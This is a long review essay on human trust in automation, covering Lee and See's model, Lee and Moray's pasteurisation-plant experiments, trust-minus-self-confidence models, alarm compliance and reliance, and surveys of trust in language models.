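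Lee and See's explanation is that vivid, concrete images provoke stronger feelings than abstract data. They draw this from research on how people judge risks, and they acknowledge that little work had examined how interfaces affect feelings. A simpler explanation, that people take a detailed picture as a sign that the system has detailed knowledge, would also fit. In that case, people would be mistakenly inferring the system's process from its performance.

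The same responses can help people if the designer ties the feature to the system's capability. Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) showed participants several sources of information and used brightness to indicate how reliable each was. Participants gave the reliable sources more weight. Lee and See suggest that designers could use image quality, and perhaps how synthetic a voice sounds, in a similar way.

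### Purpose without intentions

Lee and See regard loyalty, goodwill and shared values as the most fundamental elements of trust between people, but these all require intentions, which automation does not have. This raises an objection to treating purpose as benevolence, because either trust in a machine would then lack its most important basis or people who trust machines would be mistaken.

Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions because they build it for a purpose. They add that people may attribute motives to machines anyway, especially to sophisticated ones with human characteristics such as speech.

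The first reply works, but it changes what purpose means. Benevolence is about whose interests someone has at heart, whereas Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation within the designer's intent. A person may use an app exactly as intended by designers who wanted to keep people scrolling. A tool with well-meaning designers may also be useless outside the range they had in mind. On the Royal Majesty, nobody had reason to doubt the manufacturers' goodwill, but the autopilot was receiving data that its designers had never meant it to handle.

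For industrial equipment, asking about scope is probably more useful than asking about motives, since the employer and the manufacturer usually want the plant to run well. A consumer who takes advice from a company's product has to ask about both. Lee and See put the two questions under one heading, which makes it easy to answer one and overlook the other.

Their second reply explains why people believe machines have motives but does not show that those beliefs are true. Lee and See warn that giving a computer a conversational manner may lead people to expect human qualities it lacks, and they advise designers to evaluate such features carefully.

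### Which basis comes first

Rempel and colleagues thought that trust in a partner starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith, a belief that goes beyond the available evidence. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. Muir and Moray (1996) tested this in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, with people running a simulated plant in which they could control a pump by hand or leave it to the automation. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Faith was the best predictor of their overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir expected.

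Lee and See resolve the conflict by treating the three bases as kinds of information instead of stages. The operators read a description of what the automation was for before they saw much of what it did, so they started with purpose. Couples usually start by watching each other's behaviour. On this view, the order depends on what people learn first. Lee and See point out that temporary work groups, whose members have to trust one another at once, also depart from the usual sequence.

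The finding has not held up well, although the explanation for it is sensible. Jieun Lee's University of Tsukuba thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), describes a replication with a rebuilt version of the milk pasteurisation plant. Twelve male students took part, and the analysis covered the nine who did not let the plant crash. After their first use of the automatic pump, ratings of dependability accounted for 90 percent of the variation in overall trust, compared with 45 percent for faith and 42 percent for predictability. Dependability remained the best predictor at all three later points. It also best predicted initial trust in a driving simulator and in a second replication with engineering students. In that replication, however, faith was the best predictor among participants who felt they understood the plant's mechanisms.

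Jieun Lee suggests that people have changed since the 1980s as automation has become common. The students in the first replication left the pump on automatic for about 64 percent of the time, against about 12 percent in the original experiment. The difference could also come from the students' culture or details of the simulation that the researchers had to guess.

The wording of the questions may matter more. The dependability question was how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job. This is very close to asking how far the operator trusted it, so a strong relation between the two is unsurprising. The faith question was how well the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, which is a prediction about performance and does not mention the designers. Neither the original result nor the replications can therefore show when beliefs about purpose, in Lee and See's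 sense, begin to matter. Their claim that the order depends on the available information is still the most plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied which information people received first.

### Beliefs about language models

People judge a language model's answer largely by its text, so the product and the display are the same thing. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite experiments in which people trusted answers more when they contained references, even fabricated ones, until they checked the references. Fluent, well-structured answers also seemed more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate. A reference resembles process information because it appears to show where an answer came from, but a model can produce one without using any source.

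Ryser and colleagues studied how hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false, affect people's trust. In December 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly with open questions about ChatGPT. Five had never used a language model like ChatGPT. Of the rest, 68 percent said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49 percent reported no change, 20 percent a slight fall and 31 percent a significant loss.

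The answers include examples of all three of Lee and See's routes. One participant did not check ChatGPT's output because they presumed it came from valid Google sources, reasoning from a doubtful belief about process. Another had thought ChatGPT was reputable. A third followed gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. A few people lost trust during the survey, when it showed them an example of a hallucination, and one said they now felt insecure about every answer they had ever received. This is what we would expect of trust with a single basis, though a handful of comments can't establish it.

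Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the situation, but their definitions make this hard to assess. They credit Lee and See with the distinction between too much, too little and calibrated trust, yet they define all three by how well reliance matches the system's performance. Lee and See compare trust with capability and treat reliance as a later step. The difference matters because much of the evidence for calibration concerns what people do: 38 percent said they always verified answers, 51 percent sometimes and 11 percent never. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless and 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be right. Unless the important questions were also harder, ChatGPT was equally accurate in both cases, so the participant was probably describing a readiness to act on the answer, which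 can sensibly vary with the stakes, rather than a change in belief about the system.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and in two of the groups they also explained the mechanisms behind the risks, such as how a model generates text from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five scripted health conversations and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

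Trust averaged 2.73 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones did. Reading about the mechanisms, which are process information in Lee and See's terms, made a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. Everyone who read about the mechanisms also read about the risks, so this result doesn't show that process information is useless. But people seem to have learned more from seeing what goes wrong in the kind of task they had in mind.

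Only three of the trust score's eleven statements are about beliefs, namely that AI assistants are effective, honest and interested in the user's well-being. These match Mayer and colleagues' three qualities almost word for word. Most of the others are about willingness to rely on the assistants, share information with them or follow their advice, which Lee and See would call intentions. Zhou and colleagues also report the parts separately, and the cards lowered the belief score as well as the others. Nobody compared the new beliefs with how well the models perform, so it is not known whether they were more accurate.

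Participants also compared the cards with their own experience. One objected that the AI in the examples gave much worse answers than any they had used, and another responded to an explanation of the mechanisms by saying that the model does sometimes give its source. Others drew lessons that Zhou and colleagues had not intended. One participant concluded from an example about privacy that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

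The cards had less effect on what people thought they should do. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that readers would become more confident in deciding when to use a language model for health questions, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, not a reliable difference. Readers of the cards became less favourable to language models, relative to ordinary web search, for medical questions and for help living with a condition. People preferred the models for companionship whether or not they had read the cards.

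## From trust to the intention to rely

Zhou and colleagues showed people cards that lowered their trust in AI assistants, but someone who trusts an assistant less may still plan to use it if the alternative looks worse. In Lee and See's model, the intention to rely on a system also depends on self-confidence, perceived risk, workload, the effort of engaging it and the wish to explore how it behaves.

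### What trust combines with

Self-confidence matters because the usual alternative to automation is doing the job oneself. Lee and See cite a 1997 study by Kantowitz and colleagues of a navigation aid for drivers. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where drivers were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. In a 1999 study of automated hazard signs, drivers with both low trust and low self-confidence faced a dilemma that increased their workload.

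Perceived risk depends on the stakes as well as on the system. Suppose an operator believes that a controller fails once in 100 runs, and she values a successful run at one unit. If a failure loses her 20 units, she expects to gain 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 units per run by using it. If a failure could injure someone, and she counts that as a loss of 500 units, she expects to lose about 4 units per run. Her opinion of the controller is the same in both cases, but she would sensibly plan to use it only when the stakes are low.

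Setting up automation can also take more time than it saves, even when the automation is capable and the operator trusts it. A controller that takes four minutes to configure and saves one minute per batch is not worth engaging for three batches. A heavy workload can strengthen or weaken the intention to rely, since a busy operator has more reason to hand over a job but less attention to spare for doing so. Exploration can even reverse the usual link between trust and intention, since an operator may switch on a controller she distrusts to find out whether a repair has worked.

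Lee and See loosely call most of these influences attitudes, though a perceived chance of injury is a belief. They give no formula for combining the influences, and researchers who have proposed one have mostly dealt only with self-confidence.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The best-known evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Neville Moray, describes four experiments with the plant. Lee and Moray published the results of the second under the same title in 1994. Operators could leave each of three subsystems to an automatic controller or run it by hand, and faults disturbed the plant as they worked. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with their choice of automatic or manual control.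 A later version of the plant, described in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), gives an idea of the task. Operators set two pumps and a heater, and tried to produce as much orange juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it.

Operators who had little trust in the automation and were confident in themselves were more inclined to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended towards the automatic controllers. This suggests that use of automation follows trust minus self-confidence, which makes sense only if the two ratings measure different things. Lee and Moray checked this by measuring each in several ways and seeing which measures agreed. They found that trust was specific to a particular controller and independent of self-confidence.

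Lee then fitted a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier values. It accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. Those figures are high for a model of human behaviour, but they do not measure the effect of trust minus self-confidence alone because, as Gao and Lee explain, the model also included each operator's previous use of the automation and individual bias towards one form of control. Previous use can predict a great deal by itself. If an operator leaves a pump on automatic for ten runs and then on manual for ten, always guessing "the same as last time" gives the right answer for 18 of the 19 runs after the first.

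Reassuringly, the same kind of model also described operators' choices under different faults in the third experiment. Lee also found that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. Some of the bias in the model may therefore be an attitude too, though towards automation in general rather than this controller.

Gao and Lee turned the rule into an explicit model of intention. In their version, beliefs about what the automation and the operator can do shape trust (T) and self-confidence (SC). The difference between these is the operator's preference (P) for automatic control, which they identify with the intention:

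P = T − SC

Trust changes gradually:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief + random variation

Here, s is the weight of new information, and self-confidence changes in the same way. The operator switches to manual control only when P falls below a negative threshold, and back to automatic only when P rises above a positive one.

The example below uses a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27, both from Gao and Lee's simulations. The other numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the random variation. The operator's self-confidence stays at 0.5, and she can see how well the automation is working even when she is not using it.

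| Run | Belief about the automation | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fault | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Automatic |
| 1 (fault begins) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 (fault repaired) | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.31 | Automatic |

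In run 2 she slightly prefers manual control but stays on automatic, and in run 5 she slightly prefers automatic but stays on manual. A weak preference does not make her switch, which is one reason previous use helps predict the next choice.

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who used the later version of the plant. Most of them used one form of control throughout each run, which the threshold helps to explain. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how people divided their time. However, Gao and Lee chose some of the values to fit the same data, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

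### Harder tasks and the choice of an aid

If trust minus self-confidence drives people's choice to use automation, a harder task should affect that choice mainly by lowering their self-confidence. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) examined this in three experiments, after a review of earlier studies showed only a weak correlation between trust and use.

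In the first experiment, 155 undergraduates ran a simulated warehouse. On one side of the screen a truck slowly filled with packages, and they had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other side they matched four-letter package codes, which Patton made harder by using letters that look alike. An automated aid displayed a red message when it was time to dispatch the truck, but it was wrong for 2 trucks in every 15. Participants tried the task with and without the aid at each level of difficulty, then chose whether to have it for another block.

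The harder codes reduced accuracy on both tasks and raised participants' reported workload, but the shares who turned on the aid at the two levels, 60 and 55 percent, did not differ statistically significantly. Their confidence hardly changed either, averaging 6.55 out of 10 on the easy version and 6.33 on the hard one. Self-confidence exceeded trust most among those who never chose the aid and least among those who chose it both times. Trust alone distinguished only the people who never used the aid from everyone else.

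This supports the general idea, but not the literal rule that people use automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Self-confidence averaged about a point higher than trust, yet more than half of the choices favoured the aid. One explanation is that a person who rates both her trust and her self-confidence at 5 out of 10 does not necessarily expect equally good results from the machine and from herself. Another is that someone can accept an alert and still use her own judgement, whereas handing a pump over to automation means giving up control of it.

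Patton asked for the ratings after the choices to avoid prompting people to think about trust, so the choices could have affected the ratings. Task order also had an effect that the rule cannot explain. Participants who began without the aid chose it more often than those who began with it, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was almost identical in the two groups. Patton suggests that starting without the aid may have made its benefit easier to notice.

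The second experiment used a harder task, and the difficulty was in the part that the aid helped with. Fifty-one people took part online, and Patton analysed data from fifty. They steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others and had to work out which one was pursuing them or copying their movements. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised accuracy from 26 to 43 percent. Participants turned it on in 52 percent of trials with five ships and 63 percent with twenty. That difference was significant when Patton compared the two extremes, but the number of ships had no reliable effect in the test across all four levels.

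Use of the aid correlated at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence and at 0.25 with trust alone. Patton treats this as agreeing with the warehouse result, but neither correlation was statistically significant, and subtracting self-confidence made little difference. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to use it. That would be odd if people chose according to their actual ability, but less so if they misjudge how well they are doing.

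Patton's third experiment was an attempt to change how difficult the task seemed without changing how difficult it was. Ninety people did the ship task with 15 ships, after starting with either 2 ships or 28. Patton expected 15 ships to seem harder after 2 than after 28, but the groups rated the difficulty about the same and did not differ reliably in their use of the aid. Use did vary with the actual number of ships:

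| Number of ships | Accuracy | Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | Trust minus self-confidence | Use of the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 74% | 2.37 | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.06 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.29 | 1.18 | 83% |

Patton concludes that perceived workload and the gap between trust and self-confidence both influence use. The figures are consistent with this, but the experiment cannot show which factor mattered, because actual difficulty, perceived difficulty and the gap all rose together and the attempt to change perceived difficulty separately failed. The experiment does suggest that the harder codes in the warehouse may have had so little effect because difficulty changes people's plans mainly when it changes how they compare themselves with the machine.

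Subtracting one rating from another also increases random error, as Patton acknowledges. If the two ratings have independent random errors, each with a variance of 1, their difference has an error variance of 2. In the third experiment, Patton therefore also asked people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task.

A further limitation is that Lee and Patton both recorded ratings and use, but had to infer intention. That inference is fairly safe when people can turn on an aid with one click, but less safe when they have to configure a controller while other things are going on.

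### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model, trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another. It depends on how the person judges the other's ability, integrity and benevolence, and on the person's own general readiness to trust. The person then compares this trust with the perceived risk of the situation and acts if the trust is greater.

Lee and See classify willingness as an intention, which fits Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust but not quite their model. Suppose a manager is fairly willing to depend on a new colleague, and lets him negotiate a small contract but not a large one. For Mayer and colleagues, her trust may be the same in both cases and only the risk differs, whereas for Lee and See, she intends to rely on him only for the small contract. Trust as Mayer and colleagues define it is thus closer to action than an attitude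 is, but it is not yet a settled plan.

In *Trust Us*, Kyra Wisniewski, Christina Ting and Laura Matzen try to reconcile the two usages by calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention a person forms after weighing that attitude against perceived risk. They point out that someone may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour and still stay on her usual road. She expresses an attitude in what she says and an intention in the road she chooses.

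They develop the example with two commutes. On one, the driver has left in good time, and an outdated navigation system suggests local roads. If she stays on the motorway, she will probably arrive slightly early, whereas the local roads could make her early or late. On the other commute, an accident has blocked every lane, and a much better system tells her to take the next exit. Taking the exit would get her to work early, and staying on the motorway would make her late. But she decides based on what she believes, so if she thinks the motorway will clear quickly and the detour will be slow, she will ignore good advice.

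"Perceived risk" has an unusual meaning here. Wisniewski and colleagues use it for every attitude that is not about the AI system, including self-confidence. In the example, it means how the driver expects to fare without the system, so the worse she expects the motorway to be, the more willing she is to follow the navigation system. In Mayer and colleagues' model, by contrast, more risk makes a person less likely to act on trust. Wisniewski and colleagues' comparison is more like trust minus self-confidence, since both compare what a person expects from the machine with what she expects without it.

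Wisniewski and colleagues' reading of Mayer and colleagues (1995) also requires a change of wording. They insert "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust" in a sentence about people comparing trust with risk. This makes the sentence consistent with Lee and See, but Mayer and colleagues defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable, not as the perception behind it.

*Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)*, a theoretical paper on the software that organisations use to analyse their data, offers a different solution. It criticises Mayer and colleagues for not separating trust from intention, and proposes four steps. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement of the system's qualities, and trust is a felt state of being willing to depend on it. Intention and use follow. Perceived risk affects how strongly trust leads to intention. The four works therefore use the same few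 words for different things:

| Work | Judgement of the system or person | Attitude or felt state | Willingness or plan | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and See | Beliefs | Trust | Intention | Reliance |
| Mayer and colleagues | Perceived trustworthiness | No separate term | Trust | Risk taking |
| *Trust Us* | Perceptions of the system | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust | Use |
| *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)* | Perceived trustworthiness | Trust | Intention | Use |

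Defining trust as willingness has two advantages. It makes accepting the chance of being let down part of trust, whereas Lee and See mention vulnerability only as a feature of the situation. On their definition, a person could trust a system highly and never be prepared to depend on it for anything, which many people would hesitate to call trust. Willingness is also closer to the act of relying, so it should predict reliance better.

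The drawback is that willingness can change for reasons unrelated to the system. If Carla, the operator who prefers her own manual control, took a course and became even better at controlling the system manually, she would be less willing to rely on the controller, although she had learned nothing new about it. An engineer who mistook this for a loss of trust and made the controller more reliable would not be addressing the cause, which is Carla's improved skill.

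Wisniewski and colleagues' new name, "perceived trustworthiness", avoids this confusion but creates a smaller one, because it sounds like the name of a belief. The paper on management information systems uses it that way. Ben, who knows that the controller is reliable but is still uneasy about it, might rate its trustworthiness highly, which would leave no term for his unease. Lee and See's usage seems the most practical for explaining why people do or do not rely on a machine, provided that researchers also measure willingness.

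The two usages are still easy to mix up. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) credit Lee and See with defining trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions in an uncertain situation. The willingness to be vulnerable is from Mayer and colleagues' definition, and only the uncertain situation is from Lee and See's. Shortly afterwards, they describe trust as the user's attitude. This matters for their proposal to teach people how machine learning works so that their trust matches what AI systems can do. Students who became less willing to depend on AI after such a course might have changed their view of the systems, or might just have become more confident in working without them.

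### Handing work to a machine or a person

Self-confidence and risk apply whether the partner is a machine or a person, but some considerations apply only to human partners. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) found one in *The dynamics of trust* by comparing delegation to an automatic controller with delegation to a supposed human operator.

Participants were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed human if they thought this partner saw them as untrustworthy. That concern would hardly arise with a machine, which forms no opinion of its operator. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that responsibility may also matter, because an operator working with a machine may feel ultimately responsible for the outcome, whereas two people may see responsibility as shared. This would help explain why delegation depended more closely on trust when the partner was a machine, but it is an interpretation,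 as the experiment did not isolate this effect.

So a formula for delegating to automation cannot be applied unchanged to delegating to people, or vice versa. Someone who judges a colleague's ability correctly may still delegate work that she would have done better herself if she wrongly thinks the colleague has a low opinion of her.

### Beliefs, trust and intention in one survey

Researchers have to infer the intention to rely from pasteurisation experiments, but they can ask about it in surveys. Many surveys of new technology use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis and colleagues derived from Fishbein and Ajzen's theory in 1989. In the original model, beliefs about a system's usefulness and ease of use shaped an attitude towards using it, and that attitude shaped the intention to use it. Later versions dropped the attitude because beliefs seemed to affect intentions more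 directly. This challenges Lee and See, who treat trust as an attitude that links beliefs to intentions.

In *On the Role of Beliefs and Trust for the Intention to Use Service Robots*, Kraus, Miller and colleagues (2023) argue for putting an attitude back into acceptance models. They think some of the beliefs in these models are too broad to explain much. For instance, the belief that a system will help a person do a job better is hard to distinguish from the intention to use it, since few people would plan to use a system they considered useless. They surveyed 400 people online about service robots in general and about one specific assistance robot. When they removed the broad beliefs about performance and reliability from their model, narrower beliefs made up for the loss.

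In the resulting model, beliefs affect trust, and trust affects the intention to use a robot. People's trust in robots in general depended on how competent and easy to use they believed robots to be. Their trust in the specific robot depended on its perceived competence and on what other people thought about using it. Others' opinions mattered more for a robot in a public place than for one in a private home. In Fishbein and Ajzen's formula, other people's expectations affect intention directly. This result suggests that they may also affect it indirectly, through trust.

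The survey supports Lee and See's order but does not establish it. Someone who already likes the idea of a robot may give high ratings to its competence, their trust in it and their intention to use it, and the statistical model cannot fully rule that out. Kraus and colleagues also measured acceptance as the intention to use a robot, and did not observe whether people went on to use one. *Trust in Management Information Systems (MIS)* points out that research on technology often treats intention and use as the same, although people do not always use the systems they intend to use.

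## Reliance as behaviour and its effect on later trust

Reliance is what people do with a system, regardless of what they intended, and an observer can record it without asking them. For example, an observer can record that a pump ran on automatic control from 10:00 to 10:40, or that a driver took the exit the navigation system recommended. Using or not using a system also affects what a person learns about it, so reliance can change the beliefs and trust that led to it.

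### Degrees of reliance

Most systems allow partial reliance. People can vary how long they use a system. Gao and Lee, for example, scored each four-minute trial in their juice plant by the share of time spent on automatic control. People can also hand over some functions and keep others, like a pilot who lets the autopilot hold the altitude but steers by hand. If a system only supplies information, they can divide their attention between its output and the raw data.

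Operators can also vary how often they check the automation. In the last experiment of his dissertation, Lee found that operators monitored automation more frequently when they did not trust it. Two operators might leave a pump on automatic for a whole shift, one looking at it every minute and the other every half hour. The plant's log would show the same reliance for both, although the second depends much more on the automatic control.

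Operators can also be recorded as using automation when they never decided to use it. In Gao and Lee's study, the plant began every trial under automatic control, so an operator who did nothing was relying on the automation.

### When an intention does not become reliance

Lee and See write that lack of time and mistakes in configuring the system can keep a person from acting on an intention. Dan, for example, had no time to set up the controller because he was dealing with alarms. He also learned nothing about the controller that night, so he had no new evidence for adjusting his trust in it.

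A configuration error can do more damage than a missed chance. Suppose an operator wants the controller to heat juice to 75 degrees but types 57. She is now relying on the controller, though not in the way she planned. If she overlooks the slip, she will see that the juice is too cool, and her mistake in carrying out her intention may lead to a false belief that the controller is faulty.

Reliance can also occur without a matching intention. The officers of the Royal Majesty meant to navigate by satellite, but after the antenna cable separated, they were relying on dead reckoning without having chosen to.

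### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

An alarm gives information both when it sounds and when it stays silent, and people may trust one more than the other. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrow sense is not acting while the alarm is silent.

False alarms and misses should affect these responses differently. A false alarm is a reason to doubt the sound, and a miss is a reason to doubt the silence. Designers usually have to trade one against the other. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 checks have a fault, and an engineer can make the same detector sensitive or strict (the figures are invented):

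| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults detected | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 98 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 71% |
| Faults missed during silence | 1 in 883 checks | 8 in 983 checks |

When the detector is on the sensitive setting, an operator has good reason to doubt any particular alarm but needs to do little checking of her own while it is silent. On the strict setting, she should take alarms seriously and do some checking between them. A single score for how much she uses or trusts the detector would hide this difference.

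Some evidence fits the prediction. In simulated approaches to railway crossings, drivers tended to brake later after false alarms and earlier after missed warnings. But the two responses do not seem fully independent. False alarms appear to reduce narrow reliance as well as compliance, while misses appear to have little effect on compliance. This may be because a false alarm is hard to overlook and lowers a person's opinion of the whole device, whereas a miss may go unnoticed if it has no consequences.

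Researchers have not agreed on what the terms "reliance" and "compliance" classify. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), raised the possibility that they are two dimensions of trust. His later paper treats them as types of response, while Lee and See use them to classify automation by whether it signals that all is well or that something is wrong. Treating them as responses fits Lee and See's scheme best, since both are things people do. It also suits an ordinary alarm, which calls for both.

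### What people can observe without relying

Reliance in the broad sense affects later trust because trust depends largely on observing the system. Lee and See argue that people usually have to rely on automation for their trust in it to grow. People who distrust it are unlikely to use it, so they may never find out that it works.

The strength of this effect depends on the type of automation. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar with the automatic sorter on a photocopier. The radar keeps showing aircraft whether or not the controller accepts its information, so she can judge it against other information. People can see what the sorter can do only when they use it. An automatic pump controller is like the sorter. When an operator runs the pump by hand, the flow of juice is evidence of her own skill, and the automatic controller produces nothing for her to judge.

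Gao and Lee simulated both types. Simulated operators relied equally on both until the faults ended, then returned sooner to the type they could observe throughout. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference could reconcile some conflicting experiments. In one, trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover, while in others participants resumed using repaired automation without delay. This explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

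Oddly, Gao and Lee classed their own plant with the radar. Every trial began on automatic control, so even operators who preferred manual control observed the automation again each time. Designers could also start systems on automatic control wherever a short trial of it is safe.

A language model is mostly like the pump controller. Someone who stops asking it questions no longer sees answers they could judge, so they may remain distrustful even after the developer replaces the model with a better one.

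### Lee and Moray's experiment on faults

Lee and Moray (1992) reported the experiment in which trust in the pump did not fully recover. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes its design. Participants ran the simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, the first ten as training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40, and during a fault the pump did not respond accurately to its setting.

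Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault began. The effects of both temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials. According to Lee and See, trust declined and then recovered when a fault was temporary. When a fault persisted, trust declined until the operators understood it and learned to work around it. Separate ratings for the different bases of trust roughly fit Lee and See's theory. Changes in the plant's performance showed up most in the performance ratings, and the presence of a fault in the process ratings.

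Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the trust ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that both Lee and Moray reviewed, give its values. Multiplied out, it reads:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T(t) is trust on trial t, on a scale from 1 to 10, and P is the plant's performance as a percentage. F is 0 when there is no fault and otherwise codes the fault's size, from 1 for a 15 percent error to 4 for a 35 percent error. Trust on each trial is therefore 57 percent of its previous value plus the effects of faults and performance on that trial and the one before. Adding older trials did not improve the fit.

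To see what the equation implies, suppose that performance stays at 80 percent and a fault of the largest size begins on trial 1. It either ends after that trial or continues:

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Much later | 9.1 | 5.0 |

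Most of the effect is immediate, and the rest takes several trials. In a real plant, a fault would probably lower performance too, so trust would fall further than it does here. The equation can represent operators learning to cope with a persistent fault only through a change in performance. If they raised performance from 60 to 80 percent, trust would eventually rise by about 2.3 points.

A more serious gap is that the equation always returns trust to its old level once a fault is gone and performance is back to normal, but Lee and See report that trust in the pump did not recover fully. They suggest that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automation was working. The equation cannot represent this because it has no term for whether anyone was using the automation.

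Lee and Moray's model is also closely tied to one experiment. At 100 percent performance, it predicts that trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. Raeth and Reising, who wanted to predict how pilots would share work with a computer, had to invent a code for total failure because the largest fault in the experiment was 35 percent. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that Lee and Moray neither explained nor tested the assumption that the influences on trust simply add up.

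### How a repair can go unnoticed

A simpler case shows what happens when trust affects use and use affects observation. The numbers are invented, and trust follows Gao and Lee's equation without its random variation. At each step, an operator's trust moves a fifth of the way towards the capability she observes, and she relies on the controller as long as her trust is at least 0.6. Capability and trust both start at 0.9, then a fault lowers capability to 0.5.

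The initial gap between trust and capability is 0.4, and each step leaves four-fifths of it. After n steps, her trust is:

0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ

This gives 0.605 after six steps and 0.584 after seven, so at step 7 her trust falls below the threshold and she switches to manual control. Engineers then repair the controller, restoring its capability to 0.9 from step 10. The table compares her with someone who can watch the automation without using it, as with a radar display.

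| Step | Capability | Trust in a pump controller | Trust in a display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.584 | 0.554 |
| 10 (repaired) | 0.9 | 0.584 | 0.623 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.584 | 0.723 |

The display's user trusts it less at first, because she keeps seeing it fail. But she also sees the repair and starts relying on the display again at step 10. The pump operator's trust stays at 0.584. If the engineers had repaired the controller in time for step 7, the operator would still have been using it, and her trust would have risen to 0.664. A repair one step later would have had no effect on her.

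Real operators are unlikely to stay stuck forever, because they may hear about the repair from colleagues or switch the controller on to see what it does. In Gao and Lee's full model, a belief also drifts back towards its starting value when a person gets no new information. They tried several drift speeds, and the one that fitted their data slightly better than the extremes closes 2 percent of the remaining gap per step. At that speed, a belief that had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 would take 15 steps to get back to 0.6. The operator might then try the controller again, whether or not anyone had repaired it.

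### Small differences at the start

Two people who follow the same rule can end up with very different levels of trust, even if they start with similar ones. Suppose a controller has a capability of 0.9, and two new operators, who start with trust of 0.62 and 0.58, will each use it only if their trust is at least 0.6. The first switches it on, sees it work well and reaches a trust of 0.87 after ten steps. The second runs the plant by hand and stays at 0.58. The difference between them has grown from 0.04 to 0.29, although the second would have seen the same performance if they had used the controller.

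Lee and See think this process may help explain why people differ so much in their trust in automation, and why some end up with fully automatic control and others with fully manual. Self-confidence could widen these differences. In the data Gao and Lee used, people's self-confidence rose markedly when they took manual control during automation faults. An operator who avoids the automation may therefore become more self-confident without learning anything about it.

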